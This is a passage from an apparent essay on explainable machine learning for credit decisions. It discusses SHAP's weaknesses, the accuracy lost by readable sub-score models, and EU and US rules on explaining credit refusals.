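Recent critics question whether the numbers these methods produce measure importance and whether they are stable enough to rely on, but nobody has refuted the arithmetic.

The most serious objection comes from *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026). One of its examples is a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is always 1. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second. When both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, so the second makes no difference.

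SHAP's usual definition compares average outputs. The average over all four combinations is 0.75. It rises to 1 if you fix the first input and to 1.25 if you fix the second. The Shapley value of the first input is therefore

½ (1 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1.25) = 0,

while the second input gets 0.25. The only input that matters for this case gets no credit, and the irrelevant one gets all of it.

Létoffé and colleagues, like *The Explanation Game* (2025), attribute the problem to the choice of v, the function that gives each set of inputs a value, rather than to the Shapley value itself. They propose setting v(S) to 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the output and to 0 otherwise, which ties attributions to the sufficient reasons discussed earlier. For A, the repayment score then gets 1 and the fraud risk gets 0, without any baseline. For B, who had to pass both tests, each score gets ½. No contribution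 can be negative under this definition, so these attributions could never show that A's older account had helped.

They also compared the two definitions on eleven data sets, measuring how well the rankings agreed at the top, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.84 on the iris flowers and 0 on handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation. That is too strong given the iris result and a 0.70 on another data set, but agreement was at most 0.53 on the other nine. Low agreement doesn't show which definition is better. The worked examples are stronger evidence, at least for people who want an attribution to identify what guaranteed a decision. Someone who wants to know why an output differs from the average could still prefer SHAP's definition. SMACE has the same weakness when it uses SHAP to explain the networks.

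*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) shows why people shouldn't treat an attribution as advice. Suppose a model's output is x₁ − x₂² and a person's x₂ is 4. The Shapley value of x₂ for this person is −3 if x₂ is spread evenly from 2 to 5 in the population, and +12 if it is spread evenly from 2 to 8. In both cases, raising x₂ would lower this person's output. The sign reflects how the person compares with the population, so it can't be used to decide whether to raise or lower x₂.

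Estimates can also vary even when the definition stays the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces different explanations of one prediction to three sources of randomness: which combinations of inputs the tool samples, which background cases fill in the missing values, and how the model was trained.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, tested attributions on a credit system in which four boosted forests and a neural network each predicted default and a small network combined their predictions. Pratama and Tseng ran SHAP and LIME on the whole system, because attributions for one part would not explain the system's decision. The two methods agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs, but there were only 17 inputs, so two random lists of ten would share about six. The methods agreed much less on the order, with a rank correlation of 0.43,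 which could easily be due to chance.

Pratama and Tseng also worry that the sign for applicants' income was about as likely to be positive as negative. This could be normal, because if the comparison is with a typical applicant, a high income should lower the predicted risk and a low income should raise it. Their other finding is more troubling. They used a small language model to put the attributions into plain English, and in one case it described three factors as raising the risk when the attributions had them lowering it.

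Disagreement between methods is probably unavoidable. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) review 105 works and conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as what it means for an input to be absent. They recommend that researchers report these assumptions along with the attributions. One result they review also affects the rescale rule, because Chen and colleagues use DeepLIFT for the neural-network parts. DeepLIFT closely matches Integrated Gradients, another well-known method, but only in simple networks and for small changes in the input. The match does not hold in networks that use attention, as most language models do. A lender that used a language model to produce its sub-scores could therefore get different attributions from the two methods.

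Other work deals with cases where one raw input affects another. For example, missed payments might lead a bank to cut someone's credit limit, which then lowers the repayment score too. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the prediction to each causal link instead of each input. They criticise earlier methods that pass attributions through a graph for assuming that only the inputs at the start have their own influence. This assumption is true of sub-scores, which a network computes entirely from the raw inputs, but it may be false of the raw inputs, since a credit limit also depends on things other than missed payments. To use the new method, the lender would have to know which inputs cause which, and it can't learn that from the design of its system.

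*XStacking* (2025) instead gives attributions to the top-level model as extra inputs. The lender's tree could then split directly on whether missed payments had lowered the repayment score by more than 0.20, and A's path would include a fact from the file. But the tree would have five inputs instead of two and no longer depend only on the named scores. Its decisions could also change if the lender picked a different baseline.

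## What the readable layer costs in accuracy

The lender's tree uses only two numbers about each applicant, so a network given the whole file might make fewer mistakes. A composite prediction can lose accuracy in two ways. The networks can drop useful information when they reduce the raw input to a few sub-scores, and a small tree can make worse use of those sub-scores than the best possible model would.

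Write X for the raw input, S for the sub-scores, Y for the correct output and T for the tree. Let L*(X) be the lowest average loss that any model could reach from X, and L*(S) the lowest from S. Then

loss of T(S) − L*(X) = [L*(S) − L*(X)] + [loss of T(S) − L*(S)],

where the left bracket is the sub-score cost and the right bracket is the top-level cost. Nobody can observe L* directly, so builders have to train strong models as stand-ins. Suppose a lender tests three models on the same new applicants:

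| Model | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained end to end | Whole file | 90% |
| Large boosted forest | Sub-scores | 86% |
| Tree three questions deep | Sub-scores | 84% |

The sub-scores reduce accuracy by about 4 percentage points and the top-level tree by about 2, so the readable system makes about 600 more mistakes than the network for every 10,000 applicants. Replacing the tree with the forest would prevent only about 200 of these mistakes, and applicants would lose the short paths that the tree provides. The lender needs better sub-scores to prevent the other 400.

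Published comparisons often leave out one of these three rows. Liu and colleagues compared ten rules with the full forest on the same inputs, so they measured only the accuracy lost at the top level. Here, that comparison would show a loss of 2 points, which a reader could easily mistake for all the accuracy lost to readability. Li compared the tree-based reward model with the network beneath it, which gives the total loss but doesn't separate its two parts. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen readable methods, but no opaque ones, on 216 data sets. Their results can help someone choose a readable model but don't show how much accuracy any of them loses compared with an opaque one.

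### Lost information and lost accuracy

Under log loss, the sub-score cost has an exact formula. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients*, shows that

L*(S) − L*(X) = I(Y; X | S),

the information about the answer that the raw input still holds once you know the sub-scores. The best forecast from S gives the true probabilities, and its average log-loss is the entropy H(Y | S). In the same way, the best forecast from X has a loss of H(Y | X). Because the networks compute S from X, knowing both is the same as knowing X, so the difference between the two entropies is the mutual information in the formula.

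Removing a leak from a sub-score increases this loss of accuracy. Suppose home ownership is the only useful fact in the files of the lender's 100 honest applicants. If the fraud score is then rounded to yes or no, the loss from using sub-scores is 0.15 bits, the amount of information about repayment that the exact score leaked.

Accuracy doesn't change in this example, because the best predictions from either score are right for 70 of the 100 applicants. Sevetlidis explains that accuracy depends only on which answer is more likely, so a 51% chance and a 99% chance count the same.

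Lost information does limit how much accuracy can fall. Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder (2025), in *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures*, derive a family of limits that includes an earlier one by Györfi and colleagues. For the share of wrong answers, the earlier limit is

increase in the lowest possible error rate ≤ √(I(Y; X | S) / 2),

with the information in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). For the honest applicants, this allows a loss of up to 23 percentage points, although the real loss is zero. To guarantee a loss of at most 4 points, the sub-scores could drop only 0.005 bits. The limit is therefore too loose to replace a direct test.

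### A shortlist of company founders

*Rule Forest* (Griffin, Yin and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system for finding founders who may build very large companies. A language model writes yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the founder have experience in venture capital?", and answers them from each founder's profile. The system counts the yeses and shortlists anyone with enough of them. Each question is in effect a one-question tree, and all the trees have equal votes.

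The data cover 9,192 founders of US companies that started between 2010 and 2016 and had raised between $100,000 and $4 million. A founder counts as successful if the company later sold or went public at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million. Each profile is a short anonymous text containing only information that investors could have had at the time.

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, reads 20 founders' profiles at a time, about half of them from successful founders, and proposes ten questions. After 25 rounds there were 240 usable questions, but a filter for similar wording left only 62.
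2. The researchers drop the questions that do no better than chance on a separate set of founders, which removed 12. The model then answers the rest for 8,204 other founders, of whom 158 (1.9%) succeeded. It can't answer "unknown", so missing information normally counts as a no.
3. A program removes questions with nearly identical answers, ranks the others and keeps the top N. It shortlists a founder who gets at least T yeses. Cross-validation sets N and T, typically to 8 and 6.

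One founder got seven yes answers out of eight, including those for media recognition and several earlier start-ups, and went on to succeed. The only no was for having a mainly technical background.

In the table, precision is the share of shortlisted founders who succeeded, and recall is the share of successful founders who made the shortlist. The last column combines precision P and recall R into one score, 1.25PR / (0.25P + R), which gives more weight to precision.

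| Method | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight vote | 10.3% | 8.0% | 0.097 |
| Learned weights, same questions | 11.2% | 6.6% | 0.098 |
| o3, shown four examples | 7.7% | 19.6% | 0.088 |
| GPT-4o-mini, shown none | 7.9% | 13.9% | 0.087 |
| Decision tree built by a language model | 6.8% | 9.5% | 0.071 |
| Hand-made features | 7.1% | 5.5% | 0.066 |
| Boosted forest on text embeddings | 12.1% | 1.4% | 0.047 |

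The vote's shortlist has about 120 founders, and about 13 of them succeed. That is one in ten, compared with one in fifty for founders picked at random. However, the shortlist misses about 145 of the 158 successes.

Griffin and colleagues conclude that making the model readable does not measurably reduce accuracy when successes are scarce, but the test could have missed a loss of a third of the vote's score. Although the vote and the learned weights have almost the same score, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.032 to +0.035. Both methods also only add up answers. A boosted forest given the same answers could use combinations of them, so it would be a better stand-in for the best possible top-level model.

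The study doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using sub-scores, because that would require a network trained on the full profiles. Direct prompting is a weak substitute for that network. o3 was given four labelled examples, while the vote's questions and settings came from thousands of founders, and both prompted models are old by the standards of late 2026. The closest substitute is the boosted forest in the last row, which used text embeddings (lists of numbers that a small network computed from each profile). Its precision was higher than the vote's but varied a lot between test sets, and it found only about two of the 158 successes.

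### Better questions matter more than better weights

The researchers also had other models write the questions. The table gives the combined score.

| Question writer | Equal-weight vote | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.097 | 0.098 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.079 | 0.066 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.048 | 0.050 |

The choice of question writer mattered much more than the choice of weights. GPT-5.2 is a stronger reasoner than GPT-4o-mini, but it wrote far fewer distinct questions. The main result uses the best of the three writers, so it may look a little better than it should.

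An investor's questions seem to have helped more. Eight of the model's questions were replaced with ones written by a partner at an early-stage venture firm, including whether the founder had sold an earlier start-up for over $50 million. Precision rose from 10.3% to 16.4%, recall fell from 8.0% to 6.4%, and the combined score rose to 0.125. The shortlist shrank to about 60 founders, and at that length the scorecard's precision was about twice o3's. At 402 founders, the length of o3's list, the two were equally precise.

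The gain in precision is promising but uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from −0.7 to +13.5 points. The researchers also had to loosen the filter for questions with similar answers. Three of the investor's questions got a yes for only 1% to 4% of founders, so the filter would have treated them as copies of other questions that also mostly get a no. The looser filter left the program with 47 to 49 questions to choose from instead of 21 to 24, which may explain part of the gain.

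Answering all the questions for all 8,204 founders costs about $21, or a quarter of a cent per founder. It takes about 67 hours if the calls run one after another, compared with one or two hours for direct prompting. The calls can run in parallel, and a finished scorecard needs only about eight answers for each new founder. Nobody has checked the model's answers against the profiles, so some may be wrong even if the count is exact.

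### When counting beats weighting

Equal weighting goes back to work by the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others in the 1970s. A learned weight is only as reliable as the data used to fit it. If there are 15 successful founders and a question truly applies to a fifth of such people, we would expect three yeses, but one or five would not be surprising. A method that learns weights would give the question very different weights in those two cases, while a vote would count it equally in both once the question had been chosen.

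Griffin and colleagues tested this by giving both methods the same questions and varying the number of successes. At a success rate of 1.9%, the vote scored 0.088 with the fewest successes and 0.096 with all 158, while the learned weights scored 0.043 and 0.092. When the researchers raised the rate to 5% by removing unsuccessful founders, the learned weights caught up at about 100 successes. The vote's advantage therefore comes more from the small number of successes than from the low success rate.

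The scorecard was also more stable. With 15 successes, two versions of the vote trained on different parts of the data shared 51% of their questions, compared with 13% for the learned weights. A founder could still get quite different reasons from two equally good scorecards.

A second test used 5,000 loan requests from Kiva, a website where people jointly fund small loans. The task was to predict which requests would expire before reaching their target, as 4.4% did. The learned weights did slightly better on the full data. As the researchers removed expired requests, the vote overtook the learned weights and stayed ahead at every lower expiry rate, including 1.9%. The gaps were small, and Griffin and colleagues treat the result only as a sign that the pattern isn't specific to founders.

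### Is there a trade-off at all?

Rudin calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. The claim mainly concerns structured data, such as tables whose columns have clear meanings. Rudin writes that deep networks and forests often do no better on such data than much simpler models, once the data is well prepared. For example, COMPAS predicts rearrest no better than a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes.

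Rudin also objects to testing models on a fixed data set, because a readable model can help people improve the data. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data. Interpreting the results led to much larger gains, because the team found errors and false assumptions and built better inputs. The investor's questions about founders may be similar, since people can only add useful questions to a list they can read.

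*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often have over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Billa and colleagues cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between readability and accuracy. In their own tests, no readable method was consistently best at classification, so one readable model doing badly on a data set doesn't show that they all would.

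The evidence for a trade-off is strongest for very small models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin wrote with colleagues, finds no evidence of a general trade-off but reports that there is almost always one between accuracy and sparsity, "particularly for extremely small models". A tree with eight leaves is extremely small, so Rudin's position is consistent with some loss of accuracy at the top level when the tree is small enough to read at a glance.

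Models that add up separate effects can also lose accuracy. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), they do worse where interactions among many inputs dominate, but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. For example, suppose the right answer is yes when exactly one of two warning flags is present. A forest of one-question trees can get at most three of the four combinations right, while a tree two questions deep can get all four.

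Opaque models have also improved since Rudin made the claim in 2018. TabArena is a benchmark that ranks methods for making predictions from tables. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), every method in TabArena's top ten is either a tabular foundation model, which is a large network pretrained for such predictions, or a highly tuned system that automates model building. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* gives one indication of how far behind a readable model would be. It reports average scores over 49 data sets of 0.854 for the TabPFN network and 0.828 for XGBoost. Neither is readable, but a readable model that only matched XGBoost would be 0.026 behind TabPFN.

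Making a network's last step readable can reduce accuracy only slightly. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaces the final part of the network with a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. Accuracy on 55 data sets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of the original network. People can see which past cases contributed to a prediction and how much, but the opaque layers below still determine which cases are similar.

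The readable layer loses the most accuracy on images. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) report in *Making decision trees accurate again* that decision trees trail neural networks by up to 40% in accuracy on image data sets. In the earlier tests on bird photographs, Ragkousis and Parbhoo's tree on yes-or-no attributes got 46.5% right, compared with 84.4% for a black box.

Wan and colleagues cut the accuracy gap to under 1% on three image data sets, and to under 2% on the much larger ImageNet, by letting a network make the decision at every node. This recovers most of the accuracy because it moves most of the reasoning into the nodes, which are opaque. For a photograph of a cat, the path runs through "animal", "chordate" and "carnivore". But the researchers build the tree by grouping the network's own weights, and work out afterwards what each branch might mean. On ImageNet, they could name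 only some of the branches. In a tree built from a weaker network, cats, frogs and aeroplanes shared a branch.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the input. In a table, every column already has a meaning, so a readable model can use all of them and loses no accuracy to sub-scores. Rudin's claim about structured data is therefore mostly about the accuracy lost at the top level. A system that starts from photographs or text has to turn them into named scores first, and a small loss at the top level does not measure what was lost in that step.

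### Evolved questions for news, emotions and credit

*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, October 2026) shows how much the accuracy lost by using sub-scores can vary between tasks. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, write ten yes-or-no features for each task and check them for every case. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted answers, made the final prediction. The researchers then gave the language model the mistakes, how often each feature applied to each class, and how much accuracy fell when that feature was removed. The model replaced the weak features, and the process ran for 15 rounds.

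The table compares the first set of features, the evolved set and the same language model answering directly without examples.

| Task | First features | Evolved features | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotions in online comments | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

On news, the readable system was 8.4 points less accurate. The four topics are easy to recognise from a whole article, but ten yes-or-no answers leave out some of the clues. On emotions, the readable system was 2.3 points more accurate, but that is a difference of only about two comments in each 100-comment test set.

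The evolved features had the best average accuracy over the three tasks, 63.8% against 59.7% for direct answers. Without the credit task, direct answers would lead by 64.2% to 61.2%. On credit, the language model labeled 77% to 85% of applicants "at risk" when only half were, so its accuracy was close to chance. Outperforming it on that task doesn't show that a model can be made readable without losing accuracy.

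In the credit data, the most heavily weighted feature checks whether an applicant's "net fraction of revolving burden", a measure of card debt, is above 40. A computer can check that without a language model, and an ordinary decision tree could find such thresholds by itself. Butler and colleagues didn't train a tree, a forest or a network on the original columns, so their results don't show how much accuracy is lost by using the ten features instead.

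### One small tree for each user

Shulman and Wolf (2019), in *Meta Decision Trees for Explainable Recommendation Systems*, compared a readable system with strong opaque ones. Their system is a collaborative filter, which uses many people's ratings to predict what one person will like. It gives each user a decision tree with questions about single attributes, such as a film's genre or average rating. One person's ratings are too few to train a good tree, so neural networks learn from other users how to choose the questions and the values at the leaves. The finished tree makes predictions without the networks.

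The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) for two sets of film ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, and one set of joke ratings, on a scale of −10 to 10.

| Method | Films, 100,000 ratings | Films, 1 million ratings | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree for each user | 1.018 | 0.947 | 4.556 |
| Network-built tree, hard splits | 0.970 | 0.916 | 4.131 |
| Network-built tree, soft splits | 0.947 | 0.876 | 4.001 |
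| Best opaque method | 0.905 | 0.832 | 4.073 |

Shulman and Wolf describe the accuracy as typically "slightly lower" than the best published results. That is fair for jokes, where the hard trees' error is only 1.4% higher and the soft trees do better than the best opaque method. For films, the hard trees' error is 7% higher on one set and 10% higher on the other. The difference is less than a tenth of a star, but on the larger set the hard trees also do worse than SVD, a standard older method, which scored 0.868.

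Soft splits recover about a third of the gap on the smaller film set and about half on the larger one. That part of the gap comes from the top level, because the two versions differ only in how they use the questions. But a film in a soft-split tree no longer follows a single path. The rest of the gap may come mostly from the inputs. A tree whose questions cover genre and release year can't easily represent a taste that shows up only in which films the same people enjoy.

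### When the cost is small

Small trees have an advantage when examples are scarce, because they have less room to fit chance patterns. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, give a formula for this. They ask a language model for simple rules about the columns of a table, then use a few labelled cases to arrange the rules into a tree. With probability 1 − δ, the tree's error on new cases is at most its training error plus

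√( 2[(2^d − 1) log K + log(2/δ)] / n ),

where d is the depth, K the number of candidate rules and n the number of training cases. With 50 rules, 10,000 cases and 95% probability, this allowance is 8 percentage points at depth three and 22 points at depth six. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be very loose when n is small, but it shows how quickly the risk grows with depth.

The researchers report consistent accuracy gains over competing methods when there are few labelled cases, partly because the language model brings knowledge from outside the data. When they hid the column names and task description, language models' own predictions became much less accurate.

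Sub-scores can also make learning easier. Koh and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the input affects the output only through k concepts, and all relationships are linear with random noise. A model that learns the concepts first beats one that learns the output directly if k is much smaller than the number of inputs and the concepts are much less noisy than the output. The direct model has to learn the effect of every input from noisy outcomes. The concept model learns most of what it needs from cleaner concept labels and uses the outcomes only to weight a few concepts. This analysis assumes the concepts cover everything relevant.

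That assumption matters more as data accumulate. More cases help a large network catch up with a small tree, but they don't change I(Y; X | S), the information about the outcome that the sub-scores leave out. A rare outcome limits the loss in accuracy only while there are few positive cases. Once there are more, the sub-scores have to contain the information the task needs.

Language models may help find what is missing. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) have a language model compare pairs of items and explain how they differ. They then group the explanations into features and estimate each item's score on each feature. On artificial cover letters, the method recovered all the features the researchers planted, while a model asked to read the whole set at once missed some. On real online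 debates, the method was about as accurate as established ones at predicting which arguments persuade people.

With only 100 past loans and 30 defaults, the lender probably loses little accuracy by using its small tree, because a large network would have too few cases to learn from. A bank with a million loans can't assume this, but it can train an opaque network solely for comparison, a use that Rudin accepts even for high-stakes decisions. If the network clearly outperforms a large forest that uses only the two scores, the files contain useful information that neither score measures, which the bank can then look for.

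## Whether a sub-score is a reason for the person affected

Better sub-scores would mean fewer wrong decisions, but the only reason in applicant A's letter is still "your repayment score was below 0.60". A might want to understand the decline, check it, contest it, or be approved next time.

| Purpose | What A needs |
|---|---|
| Understand | What the score measures, and which facts lowered it most |
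| Check | The facts in A's file, and some way to confirm that they lead to 0.58 |
| Contest | Something A can argue is wrong, and a person who can overrule the system |
| Change | Something A can still do that would raise the score enough |

The letter helps A a little with understanding and hardly at all with the rest. Suppose A's file shows three missed payments, and the network would have given a score of 0.63 if the file had shown two. Knowing this is very useful if one of the three is a clerical error, because A can find the bank statement and ask for a correction. If A really missed all three, they can't go back and pay on time. They need to know what they can still do, for example that six more months of regular payments would bring the score to 0.61. And if A missed the payments while in hospital, they may accept every number and still want a person to consider the hospital stay,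 which isn't in the file.

Checking is the hardest of these. A can compare the file with their own papers, but only someone who can run the network can confirm that it produces 0.58 from the file.

An engineer auditing the system needs thousands of past cases with their outcomes, error rates for different groups, tests for leakage, and the ability to change inputs and rerun the networks. A's letter would give the engineer only one of those cases, and A would have no use for most of the engineer's material.

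### When a score is itself a decision

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company can make a solely automated decision that significantly affects someone only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. The GDPR also lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) applied Article 22 to credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA about it, the agency told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose the factors and their weights. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

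The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have no duty to explain its score, and the bank usually couldn't because it doesn't have the information.

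The result depends on a factual finding about how banks use the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If banks often overrode a score, the case for treating it as a decision would be weaker.

If the lender buys its repayment score from another firm, its tree shows unusually clearly how much that score matters. A score below 0.60 rules out approval on every path. A forest that adds up ten scores is a harder case, because good scores can outweigh a bad one and the Court didn't decide how much one score among many has to matter. If the lender runs the networks itself, it has all the information, so the gap doesn't arise.

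### What the company has to explain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with the content of the explanation. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

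An expert appointed by the Austrian court drew up a list of what she needed:

- the personal data used
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges of data that receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

The CJEU instead held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so sending a complex formula or describing every step isn't enough. A company also can't refuse to explain because its system is complicated. People must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. The main purpose of the explanation is to let them give their view and contest the decision.

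The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. For A, that could be the sentence about two missed payments instead of three. People can check whether their file is correct under a separate right to see their own data.

The words "actually applied" matter for surrogates, because a reason that the network did not use wouldn't meet this standard, however clear it was.

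Trade secrets don't automatically override the right to an explanation. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person can see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access in such cases, but the Court held that a country can't decide the outcome in advance.

These rules could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) describes one of them as moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating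 stance on Digital Omnibus* that they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can apply when a company, such as a lender, bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person makes the final decision. The decision must significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If that person asks, the company using the system, not its supplier, must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already gives the same right, so a fully automated credit refusal would normally come under the GDPR.

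The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the main requirements for systems on that list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

It is less clear whether people can already use Article 86. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But in the amended text, reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the delayed chapter. The Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before that chapter applies, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender could therefore argue that it owes A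 nothing under Article 86 until December 2027, or even after that date if its system was already on the market and the design hasn't changed significantly since.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders that refuse credit to give applicants specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. It expressly bars a lender from stating only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score on the lender's credit scoring system.

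*Comment for 1002.9* is the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator. It says the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had lived there too briefly. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

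Lenders can choose the reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose applicant A scores 8 points below the just-passed average for missed payments and 3 below it for savings, but 5 points below the all-applicant average for missed payments and 7 below it for savings. A's main reason is missed payments by the first approved method and savings by the second. The choice of baseline affects these methods just as it affects Shapley values.

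When a system combines a scoring stage with a human review, the CFPB wants the reasons to come from the stage the applicant failed. The same principle would suit the lender's tree. Applicant A passed the fraud test and failed the repayment test, so the letter should give facts that lowered the repayment score and leave out the fraud test.

The CFPB withdrew two circulars on this duty on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of sample forms for refusal notices. Regulation B and its official commentary are not on that list, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) counts 67 withdrawn documents and explains how consumer lawyers can keep using them in litigation.

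### Is the name of a score enough?

A lender can reasonably argue for giving only "repayment score" as the reason. The tree tested that score, so the reason is true, and it is short enough for anyone to read. The American commentary requires the reasons to be factors "actually scored", which a lender could say are the tree's two inputs, and it doesn't require an explanation of how they work. In Europe, A's score is personal data. The lender could tell A that a score of 0.60 would have led to approval, which looks like the kind of statement the CJEU had in mind. Explaining more might also expose a supplier's trade secrets.

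The argument is weakest in the United States. "Your repayment score was below 0.60" is very close to the statement that Regulation B rejects, and splitting one scoring system into two networks and a tree shouldn't make it acceptable. In the CFPB's example, a lender that refuses credit because the applicant's credit history shows overdue debts must say so, and saying that it used a credit report isn't enough. Listing the key factors behind a credit score, which another law requires, doesn't satisfy this duty either.

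In Europe, the right to an explanation is meant to help people contest decisions, and A can't contest 0.58 without knowing which facts produced it. The CJEU requires an explanation that shows people which of their data the company used. The SCHUFA ruling also counts against the lender, because the judges read Article 22 broadly so that a company couldn't avoid explaining a score by leaving the final refusal to someone else. It would be odd if a lender could avoid the same duty by adding a readable last step.

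Article 86 gives the lender its best argument for offering the sub-scores as an explanation, since "the main elements of the decision" could plausibly mean the two scores and their thresholds. But the explanation also has to be meaningful to the person who receives it.

Leakage can also make the stated reason inaccurate. If the split mostly reflected home ownership, a letter giving the honest renters the reason "fraud risk above 0.08" would probably fail the American requirement to describe the factors accurately. It would also lead the renters to try to prove their honesty, even though nobody had doubted it.

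A sub-score's name is probably not a sufficient reason by itself when the score summarises facts from someone's file. It comes closer when the score measures a single thing that the person can recognise and check, such as the age of a car. The lender could solve most of the problem by adding one sentence: "Your file shows three missed payments, and with two we would have approved the loan." To write it, the lender has to rerun the repayment network or get its supplier to do so, but it doesn't have to publish the network.

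### What happens when people use explanations

The law assumes that people can make use of a good explanation, but experiments give this only partial support.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested readable models in preregistered experiments where 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The models all made the same predictions, but they used either two inputs or eight, and only some participants could see the formula. People who saw a formula with two inputs were better at anticipating the model's predictions. But they did not follow those predictions more closely when they were good, and people who saw the formula were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers think the extra information overloaded them.

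This is a warning for the lender's staff, because someone who can recite the tree's two questions may pay less attention to whether 0.58 is a sensible score for the person they are assessing.

Naming concepts can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) had 116 clinicians diagnose skin lesions alone, then with an AI system's diagnosis, and then with the diagnosis plus an explanation in terms that dermatologists use. The AI diagnosis improved their accuracy. Adding the explanation increased their confidence and trust but did not significantly improve their accuracy further. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice may also have affected the results.

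The number of concepts also matters. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that explanations with more than about 32 concepts were much less useful to people. The lender's two scores and Li's five ratings are well below that limit, but the bird experiments used 112 attributes.

People are also poor judges of which explanations help them. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) measured whether explanations helped people predict a model's output. They found clear benefits in only a few cases, including LIME on tabular data. Participants' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it had helped. A lender therefore can't learn much about whether its letter helped applicants by asking them if it was clear.

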